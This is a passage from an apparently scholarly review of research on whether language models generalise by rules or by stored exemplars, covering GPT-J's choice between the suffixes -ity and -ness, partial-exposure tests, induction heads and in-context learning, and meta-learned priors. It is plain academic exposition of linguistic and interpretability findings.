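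The argument is convincing for familiar combinations. The noiseless learner's predictions end up in two clear classes, although it never used one verb to learn about another. A researcher could average its predictions for the to-dative verbs and call the result a category. So finding such groups in a language model's predictions or embeddings is weak evidence that the model uses categories.

The distinction is still meaningful, because two learners can make the same predictions for every familiar verb and yet differ on a verb they have never seen in a construction, if only one of them shares information between verbs. A network that stores everything in the same weights can also learn some things before others, as Saxe and colleagues' network with embeddings shows. Whether GPT-2 also learns what the members of a class share before it learns the exceptions is an empirical question. Besides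 comparing when the two kinds of learning begin, a researcher could remove from the model's internal states whatever distinguishes to-dative verbs from motion verbs, and then test whether the model still predicts different nouns after "give" and "sell".

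## Model predictions compared with rule models and exemplar models

Houghton and Kapatsinski compared GPT-2 with simple learners whose workings they knew, but they trained those learners only on invented data. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*. They trained one model that learns rules and one that stores exemplars on the language model's own training text, then checked which one's choices about new words matched the language model's. They concluded that the language model generalises by analogy with words it has stored.

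### Two endings for invented adjectives

English has two common endings that turn adjectives into nouns, "-ity" and "-ness", as in "available/availability" and "selfish/selfishness". For some adjectives the choice is almost fixed. The Pile contains 1,502 different nouns in "-ishness" and none in "-ishity". Adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" are much less predictable. Those in "-ive" have 4,508 nouns in "-ity" and 2,438 in "-ness", while those in "-ous" have 1,372 in "-ity" and 2,450 in "-ness". Hofmann and colleagues wanted variable patterns because a rule and an analogy give the same answer when nearly all the known words behave alike. Most earlier studies had looked at very regular patterns, such as subject-verb agreement.

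They tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile. For each of the endings "-able", "-ish", "-ive" and "-ous", they generated 50 invented adjectives, such as "tegornable" and "cormasive", and checked that neither the adjectives nor the nouns made from them occurred in the Pile. They calculated GPT-J's probability for each of the two possible nouns after 12 prompts, and counted the more probable noun as its prediction.

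The rule model and the exemplar model learned from the pairs of adjectives and nouns in the Pile. Each had two versions. The type-based version counted every different word once, and the token-based version counted every occurrence, so that a common word had more influence than a rare one. (A token in this sense is one occurrence of a word, not a piece of text that a language model reads.)

### The Minimal Generalization Learner

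The rule model was the Minimal Generalization Learner, which Albright and Hayes developed for English verbs in *Modeling English Past Tense Intuitions with Minimal Generalization* (2002). It begins with a separate rule for each word, such as "active" becomes "activity". When it processes another word that changes in the same way, such as "relative", it compares the two rules, keeps the sounds they share next to the ending and replaces the rest with a variable. This produces a rule that adjectives in "-tive" take "-ity". Because the model keeps as much shared material as it can, it builds up a long list of rules that range from very narrow to very broad.

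It then scores each rule. The scope of a rule is the number of known words it could apply to, and its hits are the words for which it gives the right result. The model uses these numbers to calculate a cautious estimate of the rule's reliability:

p = (hits + 0.5) / (scope + 1)

confidence = p − z × √(p(1 − p) / scope)

where z sets how cautious the estimate is. With z at 1, a rule that is right for 5 words out of 5 has a confidence of 0.79, and one that is right for 990 out of 1,000 has a confidence of 0.99. To choose an ending for a new adjective, the model finds the applicable rule with the highest confidence and ignores the others.

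### The Generalized Context Model

The exemplar model was the Generalized Context Model, which Robert Nosofsky developed to explain how people classify shapes and patterns. Like Hintzman's MINERVA 2, it compares a new item with every stored example. As Nosofsky, in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, sets it out, the probability of choosing category J for a new item i is

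P(J | i) = Σ Nⱼsᵢⱼ over the examples in J ÷ Σ Nₖsᵢₖ over all examples

with sᵢⱼ = e^(−dᵢⱼ)

Here d is the distance between two items, s is their similarity and N is how often an example occurred. In the type-based version for adjectives, N is 1 for every word. Similarity falls quickly with distance, so a few very close examples can outweigh many distant ones.

The models can disagree on invented adjectives such as "pepulative". Both versions of the rule model predicted "pepulativity", because the applicable rule with the highest confidence adds "-ity" to adjectives in "-tive". The Pile also has 88 nouns in "-lativity" and only 27 in "-lativeness". But "manipulative" is a close neighbour of "pepulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the Pile, while "manipulativity" occurs 26 times.

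The following calculation uses these counts with made-up distances. Suppose "manipulative" is at a distance of 1 from "pepulative" (a similarity of 0.37) and all the other adjectives in "-lative" are at a distance of 3 (a similarity of 0.05). Suppose also that each of their nouns occurs 20 times.

| Version | Total for "-ity" | Total for "-ness" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types | 0.37 + 87 × 0.05 = 4.7 | 0.37 + 26 × 0.05 = 1.7 | "-ity", 74% |
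| Tokens | 26 × 0.37 + 1,740 × 0.05 = 96 | 1,544 × 0.37 + 520 × 0.05 = 594 | "-ness", 86% |

(The totals use unrounded similarities.) The real models made the same choices, "-ity" with types and "-ness" with tokens. GPT-J chose "pepulativeness".

### How often each model matched GPT-J

The table gives the percentage of GPT-J's choices that each model predicted, averaged over the 12 prompts.

| Adjectives | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Exemplars, types | Exemplars, tokens |
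|---|---|---|---|---|
| "-able" | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| "-ish" | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| "-ive" | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| "-ous" | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

All four versions tied in the first two rows because they always chose "-ity" after "-able" and "-ness" after "-ish". Those rows measure only how often GPT-J followed the same pattern. GPT-J chose "-ness" for about one in ten of the "-able" adjectives, and with one prompt it produced "turgeishity" and "prienishity".

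The token-based exemplar model matched the language model's predictions best for both variable classes, but by a small margin. For "-ive", it led the token-based rule model by 2.6 percentage points, or about one word in 50, which is not statistically significant. For "-ous", it led the token-based rule model by 9 points and the type-based rule model by 4.6, or about two words in 50. Both leads for "-ous" are significant, but the 12 prompts all used the same 50 words, so they provide less evidence than 12 sets of new words would.

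With type counts, the rule model instead predicted GPT-J's choices better than the exemplar model in both variable classes. So the results favour the exemplar model only when it counts similar words in proportion to how often they occur.

Even this model predicted only about 70 per cent of GPT-J's choices, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The cognitive models agreed on only 54 per cent of the variable adjectives. If the two token-based models disagreed on the other 46 per cent, the scores imply that GPT-J's choice matched the exemplar model on about 56 per cent of those words and the rule model on 44 per cent. GPT-J's tendency to match the exemplar model is clear in the case of "pepulative" but fairly weak overall.

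### Frequency effects on regular words

The results for invented words do not rule out the older dual-route view, in which a rule handles regular words and analogy handles variable ones. Hofmann and colleagues therefore extended the test to 48,995 real adjectives from the Pile, in ten classes. GPT-J chose the noun that was more common in the Pile 89.5 per cent of the time. It did so for 84.2 per cent of adjectives in "-ive", although only about 65 per cent of the different nouns from this class end in "-ity". GPT-J must therefore have learned something about individual words as well as their endings.

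They then took adjectives for which only one of the two nouns occurs in the Pile, and measured how much higher GPT-J's log probability was for that noun than for the missing one. On a strict rule theory, speakers produce regular forms afresh each time instead of storing them, so the frequency of "selfishness" should not affect how strongly a speaker prefers it to "selfishity". But for all ten classes and all 12 prompts, GPT-J's preference was stronger for nouns that occurred more than 100 times than for those that occurred up to ten times.

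The effect was smallest in the most regular classes. Differences in how mixed the classes were accounted for about 75 per cent of the variation in the size of the effect. An exemplar model can explain this. If all of a word's neighbours take "-ness", they already determine the suffix, so a strong memory of the word itself adds little. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that GPT-J uses no rule for any of these classes, and that its regular behaviour is one end of a continuum.

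The frequency effect is good evidence against the strict theory, but next-token prediction rewards almost any learner for matching how often a word occurs. A model that had learned a rule and also memorised common words would therefore show the same effect. Evidence that a model has stored a regular word also doesn't show how it handles a word it has never seen.

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, found direct signs of such a mixture. They took words that belong to two classes, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb, and averaged a model's internal states for each word in each class. They then split each average into parts:

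average state = overall mean + word + class + word-in-class

The last part is what the model represents about "walk" as a verb beyond what follows from "walk" in general and verbs in general. All six pretrained transformers examined had this part, as well as one for the class, and it grew larger in later layers.

They also trained small networks on artificial languages in which words had no special behaviour in any class. A word-in-class part still appeared in networks with a nonlinear hidden layer. It was typically only about half a per cent of the total in the widest networks, but it was reliably above zero in 45 per cent of runs, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. Networks can therefore learn to represent particular combinations even when these are fully predictable from their parts, so word-specific information in a model is not evidence that the model lacks a general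 pattern. The study measured what the states contain but did not test which part the models use to predict a word.

### Whether people count types and models count tokens

Earlier research had suggested that people extend a pattern according to how many different words follow it, not how often those words occur. To compare people with GPT-J, Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 native English speakers to choose between the two nouns for each invented adjective, with 11 people judging each word. They also prompted GPT-4 to choose a noun, because its interface did not provide probabilities. The next table shows how often the cognitive models predicted the choices of GPT-4 and of the majority of people.

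| Choices to predict | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Exemplars, types | Exemplars, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, "-ive" | 72% | 68% | 76% | 70% |
| People, "-ous" | 56% | 52% | 64% | 52% |
| GPT-4, "-ive" | 40% | 48% | 44% | 50% |
| GPT-4, "-ous" | 68% | 76% | 64% | 80% |

The type-based exemplar model predicted people's choices best. GPT-J agreed with the majority of people on 63 per cent of the "-ive" adjectives and 50 per cent of the "-ous" ones, while GPT-4 agreed on only 44 and 40 per cent. Hofmann and colleagues argue that people can ignore how often they have met a word when judging which new words are possible, but that language models cannot.

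These percentages come from 50 words per class, so the type-based exemplar model's lead over the type-based rule model is two words for "-ive" and four for "-ous". People also hardly agreed with one another. Hofmann and colleagues report agreement scores of 0.096 for "-ive" and 0.054 for "-ous" in the supporting information to their 2024 preprint, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. For many words, the "human" answer must have been a narrow majority that another 11 people could have reversed.

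The GPT-4 result is stronger evidence for an effect of frequency than for the use of exemplars. Token counts predicted GPT-4's choices better than type counts in both rule and exemplar models. But the token-based exemplar model correctly predicted only one more word than the token-based rule model for "-ive", where the exemplar model did no better than guessing, and two more for "-ous". The cognitive models had also learned from the Pile, while GPT-4's training data are not public. This is weak support for the University of Oxford's press release *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and ‘memories’*, which presented analogy as a finding about language models in general.

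Another comparison used 2,835 rare English words. People rate a rare word as more familiar if they recognise its parts, as in "precancellation". GPT-J gave such words slightly lower probabilities than words without recognisable parts. Hofmann and colleagues infer that language models have no mental lexicon organised around types, and one of them, Janet Pierrehumbert, suggested in an interview with Ravindran (2025) that this may be one reason the models need so much training data. But probability doesn't measure familiarity. A model that recognised every part of "precancellation" should still give it a low probability, because people hardly ever write it.

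Some evidence suggests that transformers also respond to types. GPT-2 relied more on a group of contexts when the group had many distinct members, and Misra and Mahowald's models extended a construction better after seeing it with varied words. People may not use types alone either. Kapatsinski cites a 2025 journal article titled *Type and token frequency jointly drive learning of morphology*. People and models probably differ in degree.

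### Why a better match does not identify the mechanism

Researchers have long compared the same two cognitive models as explanations of how people form past tenses, and each has outperformed the other in at least one comparison. *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses* (Albright and Hayes, 2003) found that the rule model predicted people's judgements of invented verbs better. The exemplar model sometimes favoured implausible forms because of a single very similar verb.

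Rácz, Beckner and colleagues, in *Rules, Analogy, and Social Factors codetermine past-tense formation patterns in English* (2014), gave 316 invented verbs to a larger group and found the reverse. The exemplar model's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.50, and the rule model's at 0.39. The exemplar model's sensitivity to single words helped with verbs such as "vurt", which resembles only one irregular verb, "hurt". The rule model was still better for verbs like "drive/drove" (0.64 against 0.37), and adding it to the exemplar model improved the predictions. Which model predicts better seems to depend on which words the researchers choose and how they set up the models.

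There are other candidates besides the rule and exemplar models. Kirov and Cotterell's neural network predicted people's choices in the 2003 experiment slightly better than the rule model did, and other analogical models select their comparison words differently. The rule and exemplar models also use only the sounds of words, whereas GPT-J takes pieces of spelling as input and may use meaning too. Some of GPT-J's unexplained choices could come from information that neither model had.

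The rule model is also an unusual one to compare with analogy, because it has thousands of overlapping rules, many covering only a handful of similar words. It differs from the exemplar model mainly in using the single best rule, whereas the exemplar model adds up all the evidence. If GPT-J combines evidence from many similar words, the exemplar model will match it better. But a network could combine evidence this way through general features learned from many words, without retrieving any stored word. As with Houghton and Kapatsinski's learners, similar choices can come from different internal workings. Hofmann and colleagues' results are evidence against GPT-J applying the single most reliable rule to each new adjective, but they do not show that it retrieves exemplars.

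### Newer models and other languages

No one appears to have repeated the comparison on a newer open model as of early December 2026. Related experiments with invented words have given mixed results.

*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) reports a test in which models inflected invented words in several languages. The number of people who speak a language predicted the models' accuracy better than the complexity of its grammar did. The models probably do better in languages where they have seen more text, but a rule learner would too, since it needs enough examples to find its rules.

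Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues tested five kinds of transformer, none of them language models, on Spanish verbs, and the results fit neither rule models nor exemplar models well. When the researchers raised the share of verbs with the irregular pattern from 10 to 90 per cent of the training data, all five became less likely to use the irregular stem for invented verbs. In the best two, the rate fell from just under 50 per cent to around 40. Rule and exemplar models predict the opposite, because more examples of a pattern should raise both the confidence of a rule and the total similarity to stored words.

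The choice between "a" and "an" looks more like a rule. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) tested Llama 3.2 and other models on 500 invented words, given as embeddings that resembled individual real words much less than real words resemble one another. The study moved these embeddings from a reference point for words that begin with a consonant towards one for words that begin with a vowel. The models almost always chose "a" near the consonant point and mostly chose "an" near the vowel point. Close resemblance to one or two known words cannot explain this, but an exemplar model that added up weak similarities to thousands of words could behave in the same way, because the choice is completely regular in English. The partial-exposure test is better suited to separating rule models from exemplar models because it sets a defining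 feature against overall similarity, and its results show rule-based generalisation from what a transformer stores in its weights.

The clearest recent evidence for analogy comes from experiments with sentences. Wilson and colleagues' experiment with the invented verb "blork" did not compare models with people. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) reports that people almost always extend such a verb from active to passive sentences, even with no evidence about what it means. None of the language models did so when a real verb with a similar meaning was hard or impossible to find, but some did when the sentences made "blork" easy to compare with a verb such as "drink". The 2026 experiment changed whether a useful analogy was available and kept the grammatical task the same. It is therefore better evidence that the successful models depended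 on analogy than a small difference in how well two cognitive models fit would be.

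## Categories learned from examples in the prompt

GPT-J's choices between "-ity" and "-ness" depend on what training stored in its weights, but a language model can also learn from its prompt. If the prompt labels several descriptions of good meals "foo" and several of bad meals "bar", many models will label the next description correctly, although neither word had that meaning in their training text. This in-context learning leaves the weights unchanged. So even if next-token prediction fails to store a particular category in the weights, it could still produce a model that forms the category while reading the prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues' transformers came close to this when they estimated the mixture of balls in a new urn.

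### The partial-exposure test

*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) presents a test that separates generalisation by rule from generalisation by overall similarity, using items with two features. In its example, colour (A for purple, B for green) determines an object's name, and shape (X for circle, W for diamond) is irrelevant. The learner sees a purple circle (AX) and a purple diamond (AW), both called "fep", and a green diamond (BW) called "dax". It then has to name a green circle (BX).

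A learner that uses the simplest rule will answer "dax", because colour alone explains all three examples. A learner that relies on overall similarity has no clear answer, because the green circle has the shape of one "fep" and the colour of the "dax". People usually follow the rule. Two other conditions help interpret a learner's choice.

| Condition | Examples | Choice by rule | Choice by overall similarity |
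|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | AX "fep", BW "dax" | Either | Either |
| Zero-shot | AW "fep", BW "dax" | "Dax" | "Dax" |
| Partial exposure | AX "fep", AW "fep", BW "dax" | "Dax" | Either |

In the cue-conflict condition, colour and shape predict the name equally well, so a consistent choice shows only which feature the learner prefers. Allen and colleagues used this condition when they asked models about a yellow cube, so their results do not show whether the models generalise by rule. The zero-shot condition tests whether the learner can use colour at all. Dasgupta and colleagues measure reliance on exemplars as accuracy in the zero-shot condition minus accuracy under partial exposure. The difference is 0 for a pure rule learner and about 0.5 for a pure exemplar learner.

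The second value is approximate. Suppose one mismatched feature reduces similarity to 0.25 and two reduce it to 0.0625. An exemplar learner that follows Nosofsky's formula then chooses "dax" 44 per cent of the time if all three examples are equally common. If BW occurs twice as often, which keeps the two names equally common, the learner chooses "dax" 62 per cent of the time. Both figures are far below the 100 per cent of a rule learner.

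An exemplar model can also pass the test if it gives colour much more weight than shape when comparing items. The test therefore measures how many features a learner relies on, and cannot show whether the learner stores its examples.

### Rules from the weights, exemplars from the prompt

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, ran two versions of this test on transformers. Each item was a vector with two parts, one for each feature. In the first version, the transformers trained on AX, AW and BW with fixed labels. The prompt contained nothing useful about BX, and the transformers always followed the rule.

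In the second version, the transformers first learned to use examples in their prompts. Each training sequence showed three kinds of item four times each, with newly assigned labels, and ended with one of the three for the transformer to label. Rules and overall similarity worked equally well in these sequences. When the researchers then put AX, AW and BW in the prompt, the transformers chose each of the two possible labels for BX about half the time. The prompt also included a third label, which belonged to other items, so the transformers were not guessing among all the labels they had seen. The result was the same when BW appeared no more often than the other examples.

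Learning in the weights does not always produce rules, though. The smaller networks that Dasgupta and colleagues trained on points in a plane fell between a rule-based and a similarity-based method, and larger networks relied more on similarity. Nor is exemplar-based learning from prompts fixed. When Chan and colleagues trained transformers on sequences that required a rule, the transformers went on to apply rules to new items in their prompts. (Other researchers have designed training to improve how models learn words from prompts.)

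Chan and colleagues also tested a language model with 70 billion parameters, using colour and shape words as the features and invented words as the labels. In control prompts where neither feature was more informative, the model tended to generalise by colour. When the examples made either colour or shape more informative, the model used that feature more often than in the control, so it was partly rule-based. A 7-billion-parameter model was less rule-based, and a 1-billion-parameter model behaved almost exactly like an exemplar learner.

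Chan and colleagues suggest that language contains many rule-like patterns and that only larger models pick them up. Their own small transformers did not become more rule-based when made larger, which fits the idea that the training data also matter. But Chan and colleagues did not vary the language models' training text, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and McClelland (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave large pretrained models the same new information either in the prompt or through further training. Overall, the models could generalise more flexibly from the prompt than from further training, with some exceptions. A model that uses rules from its weights therefore does not necessarily generalise better from them than from information in its prompt.

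### What newer models do

These language models date from 2022, and studies of newer ones have mostly used other tests. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, adapted an experiment in which people learn an invented adjective such as "wudsy". Each prompt described up to 25 sets of one to five objects, such as "medium blue rectangle", and stated which of the earlier objects were wudsy. Of the adjective's 112 possible meanings, 34 depended only on the object itself, such as "blue or small", and the other 78 also depended on the rest of the set, such as "the same shape as a yellow object".

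| Learner | Accuracy on the last quarter: object alone | Accuracy on the last quarter: other objects matter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-2, with 14 sets | 70.3% | 70.9% |

Memory could produce most of the scores in the first column, so they are not strong evidence that the models learned rules. With three sizes, three colours and three shapes, only 27 different objects are possible, and each prompt described about 75. If the objects were sampled evenly, about nine in ten of those in the last quarter had appeared earlier with the same label. A learner that remembered these labels and guessed the rest would score about 96 per cent, which is higher than people scored. Remembering labels helps much less with the second column, where the newer models beat GPT-2 by only a few points.

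Loo and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to state its rule. Its labels agreed with the stated rule 96 per cent of the time, so the statements were informative about how it labelled objects. At the end of the prompt, the stated rule was equivalent to the true one for 44 per cent of the simpler meanings and for none of the others. For the meaning "a circle or blue, but not both", GPT-4 proposed circles that were large and green or medium and yellow, which accounted for only 71 per cent of the labels. Many of its answers combined features of objects it had seen labelled as wudsy. These answers were more general than a list of examples, but often less general than the true rule.

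Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, looked at how such a summary might form. They gave five language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters lists of four words from one concept, such as sports. All five then raised the probability of other members of the concept more than that of other words. The researchers measured how the first three words changed the model's internal state at the fourth, and tried to predict this change from

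concept = A × average of the four words' embeddings

where A is a fixed matrix that strengthens some features and weakens others. This worked much better than a version that only rotated the average, leaving the relative importance of its features unchanged. It also worked at least as well as a flexible network that could treat each list differently. The advantage over rotation held for concepts left out when the researchers fitted A.

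So the prompt seems to supply the examples, while the weights supply general knowledge about which features members of a concept tend to share. That knowledge resembles an overhypothesis, although most of the concepts probably appeared in training. Word order also mattered a good deal, and an average cannot capture it. The formula is compatible with both a prototype and exemplars, because multiplying each embedding by A and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first.

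### Training data that favour learning from the prompt

In-context learning appears in language models even though nobody designed next-token prediction to produce it. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause in the training data. They trained transformers on sequences of eight handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth character to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either memorise the label or copy it from earlier in the sequence if the character had already appeared there. To test for in-context learning, they used characters that were absent from training and assigned the labels 0 and 1 afresh in each sequence.

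Models learned from the prompt only if the training data included many different characters and were bursty, meaning that a character tended to occur several times in one sequence. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning, and a further increase to 12,800 helped more. Giving a character several possible labels, or drawing it in more varied ways, also helped. Text has similar properties, since a rare name may occur five times on one page and then not again for thousands of pages. Feldman's theorem concerns rare cases that a learner has to memorise, but if a rare word has just occurred, a model can look back at that occurrence instead of relying on memorisation.

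When all characters were equally common, models either learned characters from the prompt or memorised them in their weights, but not both. When the frequencies followed Zipf's law, as word frequencies roughly do in natural language, the same model memorised common characters and used the prompt for new ones. Recurrent networks trained on the same data did not develop in-context learning.

The ability can also disappear with further training. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, repeated the experiment with up to 50 million training steps, a hundred times as many as in the original. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then declined, even though every training sequence contained the answer. Meanwhile, the training loss kept falling and the models slowly memorised more labels. Making the models deeper did not prevent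 the decline. More characters slowed it, a Zipfian distribution delayed it, and a penalty on large weights seemed to stop it.

Singh and colleagues point out that this shift from general behaviour to memorised items is the reverse of grokking. It resembles what happened to Wang and colleagues' larger models. Here too, the models were trained on the same items far more often than a large language model usually is, so a large model may never reach this stage.

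### How an induction head works

The best-understood mechanism for learning from a prompt is the induction head, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022. It is a type of attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. At each position, an attention head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from the model's internal state. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones. The better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value the head adds to the current state.

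Suppose the text so far is "The dax slept. The dax". An induction head can predict "slept" in three steps:

1. At "slept", a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token and records in the state that it was "dax".
2. At the second "dax", the induction head's query matches keys at positions where the previous token was "dax". The best match is at "slept".
3. The induction head copies the value from that position, which raises the probability of "slept".

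This works even for tokens with no meaning. It depends only on whether two tokens are identical and which token followed the earlier one, so it involves no category.

The mechanism also helps to explain why in-context learning fades. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer on shorter sequences of characters and labels. While the model was learning from the prompt, first-layer heads recorded at each label's position which character came before it, and second-layer heads found the label that followed a match for the final character. Later, the first-layer heads attended to their own positions instead. The second layer then found the label paired with the final character in training, but only if that label appeared somewhere in the prompt.

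When the researchers swapped two labels in the prompt, the model followed the prompt early in training but later gave the labels it had learned in training. The model's second layer hardly changed during this shift. Putting that layer's final weights into earlier versions of the model made little difference, except at the very start of training. Using labels from the prompt and recalling them from training therefore compete to determine the answer but rely on many of the same parts of the model. In-context learning persisted when the prompt contained the same drawing of the character that the model had to label.

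### Roles instead of tokens

An ordinary induction head cannot continue a pattern whose tokens have never occurred before. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 70B on patterns of this kind. Psychologists had earlier used such patterns with seven-month-old infants. Each prompt had two examples of an ABA or ABB pattern made from random tokens, such as "cup rain cup" and "lamp tree lamp", followed by the first two tokens of a third example. The model completed 95 per cent of the prompts correctly.

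Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that seem to do this in sequence. Symbol abstraction heads compare the tokens within an example and represent the last one by its role, A or B. Symbolic induction heads predict the next role from the earlier examples. Retrieval heads then find the token with this role in the unfinished example.

To test this, the researchers used pairs of prompts in which the same token had different roles. "Cup" comes last in both "cup rain cup" and "rain cup cup", but its role is A in the first and B in the second. When the researchers copied the output of the relevant heads from one prompt to the other, the model's prediction moved towards the answer required by the pattern in the source prompt. Because the token was the same, the heads must have carried information about its role. Removing any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability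 of the right answer to zero, while in a control the researchers had to remove almost all the heads to have the same effect. The scores that identify symbolic induction heads had a correlation of only 0.13 with those for ordinary induction heads.

The roles are abstract in that they apply to arbitrary tokens, but not perfectly so, because the heads' outputs also carried some information about the particular tokens. A also means little more than "the same as the first item in this example". According to the researchers, the heads detect a match between tokens and pass on the matching token's relative position. Nouns, by contrast, share a range of contexts, and a word remains a noun from one sentence to the next.

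A model can succeed on this task without such roles. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch and replaced the internal representation of one role with that of the other. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two patterns, the models reached 95 per cent accuracy on new sequences, but the replacement switched only 5 per cent of their answers to those of the other pattern. This proportion rose sharply with much more training, and the roles developed sooner with more diverse training data. Even then, the models developed only the first of the three groups of heads found in Llama.

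### Copying a meaning

Some attention heads copy meanings instead of tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for these heads using words made of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which one model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". When a model is about to copy this word, a token induction head attends to "w", the next token to copy, while a concept induction head attends to the end of the word, where the model tends to store the whole word's meaning.

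The researchers replaced the outputs of each kind of head with their averages, which removes any information specific to the prompt. Without its main token induction heads, Llama 2 7B could no longer copy nonsense sequences, but it could still translate words. Without its main concept induction heads, it could copy nonsense but became much worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms. It could copy ordinary English words in either case. Without 32 of its token induction heads, it paraphrased a sentence it was asked to copy. Two other models behaved similarly, but the results for a fourth were less clear.

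In another test, Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 concept induction heads while the model was translating "child" from Spanish into Italian, and inserted them while it was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model tended to produce the Chinese word for "child". The heads therefore carry the meaning of a single word, which is more abstract than a token or its position but is not a category that different words belong to.

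### Matching on a class

The clearest evidence for a category comes from prompts that give sentences arbitrary labels, like the descriptions of meals labelled "foo" and "bar". Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters handle such prompts. In the middle layers, about 20 heads add the class of each sentence to the internal state at its label. At the end of the prompt, about 90 heads in later layers compare the class of the new sentence with these stored classes and copy the labels of those that match. These later heads work like induction heads, except that they match a class instead of a token.

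The later heads are unlikely to match on general similarity. When Gao and Gao replaced one example with a sentence from the other class and kept its label, the odds of the original answer fell by a factor of about 18. Transferring only the keys at the labels, in the layers where the later heads work, reproduced most of this effect. Replacing the example with a different sentence of the same class and length changed the odds by only about 8 per cent. The sentence's other features therefore had almost no influence on the answer, as expected in rule-based generalisation.

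However, the models already knew these classes from training, such as positive and negative sentences, English and Spanish, or questions and statements. The prompt only gave each class a new name. Kim and Smolensky's experiments with BERT have the same limitation.

A similar control could test whether a model can form a category from the prompt alone. A researcher could fill a prompt with sentences from Smith's MN/PQ language, leaving out some of the permitted pairs. A model that had formed the classes should give the missing N words a higher probability than the Q words after an M word. Replacing that M word with another should barely change the total probability of N words, whereas replacing it with a P word should shift the model's predictions to Q words. An ordinary induction head could not produce this result for the missing pairs, because it only copies words that have already followed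 the same M word.

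## Experiments that add structure to the learner or the data

Some researchers think that next-token prediction on ordinary text leaves something out, but they disagree about what. They have tested their ideas by making one addition and comparing the resulting model with a standard one. Most of these additions keep the prediction loss and change the model's initial weights, its training text or the information it can look up.

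| What might be missing | What researchers add | Training objective |
|---|---|---|
| A prior over possible patterns | Better starting weights | A different objective during preparation, then next-token prediction |
| Experience of abstract structure | A short first stage on formal languages | Next-token prediction |
| Practice at learning | Many small learning problems | Next-token prediction, or giving the right output for an instruction |
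| Variety | More diverse training text | Next-token prediction |
| Memory for particular experiences | Relevant past documents in the context | Next-token prediction |
| Variables | A way to compare arbitrary symbols | Depends on the experiment |
| Perception and interaction | Images alongside the text | Next-token prediction plus a task that uses the images |

If adding structure to the learner or the data works without a new training objective, next-token prediction can produce the ability under the right conditions. If it works only with a new objective, next-token prediction may reward the wrong thing.

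### A prior in the starting weights

People may learn from few examples because they start with a prior, which makes some patterns more believable than others before they see any data. Kemp's hierarchical model has a prior about how categories are organised, but its input must already be sorted into features. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to transfer a prior to a recurrent network that could also process ordinary text. Their prior covered formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as "AB, ABAB, ABABAB", and gave higher probability to languages with short definitions.

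The preparation repeated three steps for about 25,000 languages:

1. Sample a language from the prior and draw two sets of strings from it.
2. Copy the network and train the copy on the first set by next-token prediction.
3. Measure the copy's loss on the second set, and adjust the original network so that a copy trained in the same way would do better.

If the copy takes only one training step, its weights are

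w′ = w − η × (gradient of the loss on the first set)

where w stands for the original weights and η for the step size. The preparation changes w to lower the loss of w′ on the second set. Unlike the ordinary loss on a fixed text, this objective rewards starting weights from which a little training leads to good predictions for other strings. Afterwards, the network learns each new language by ordinary next-token prediction.

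McCoy and Griffiths tested the network on 56 formal languages that were not used in its preparation. To learn them, it needed about as many examples as a Bayesian program built for such languages, while the same network with random starting weights needed roughly ten times as many. They then trained both versions on 8.5 million words spoken by parents to children. The preparation lowered perplexity (2 to the power of the average loss in bits) only from 19.75 to 19.67, a reduction of less than 0.01 bits per word. In a much smaller network trained on 1/32 of the text, the reduction was about 0.16 bits. The prepared network also did better on repeated structures, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue".

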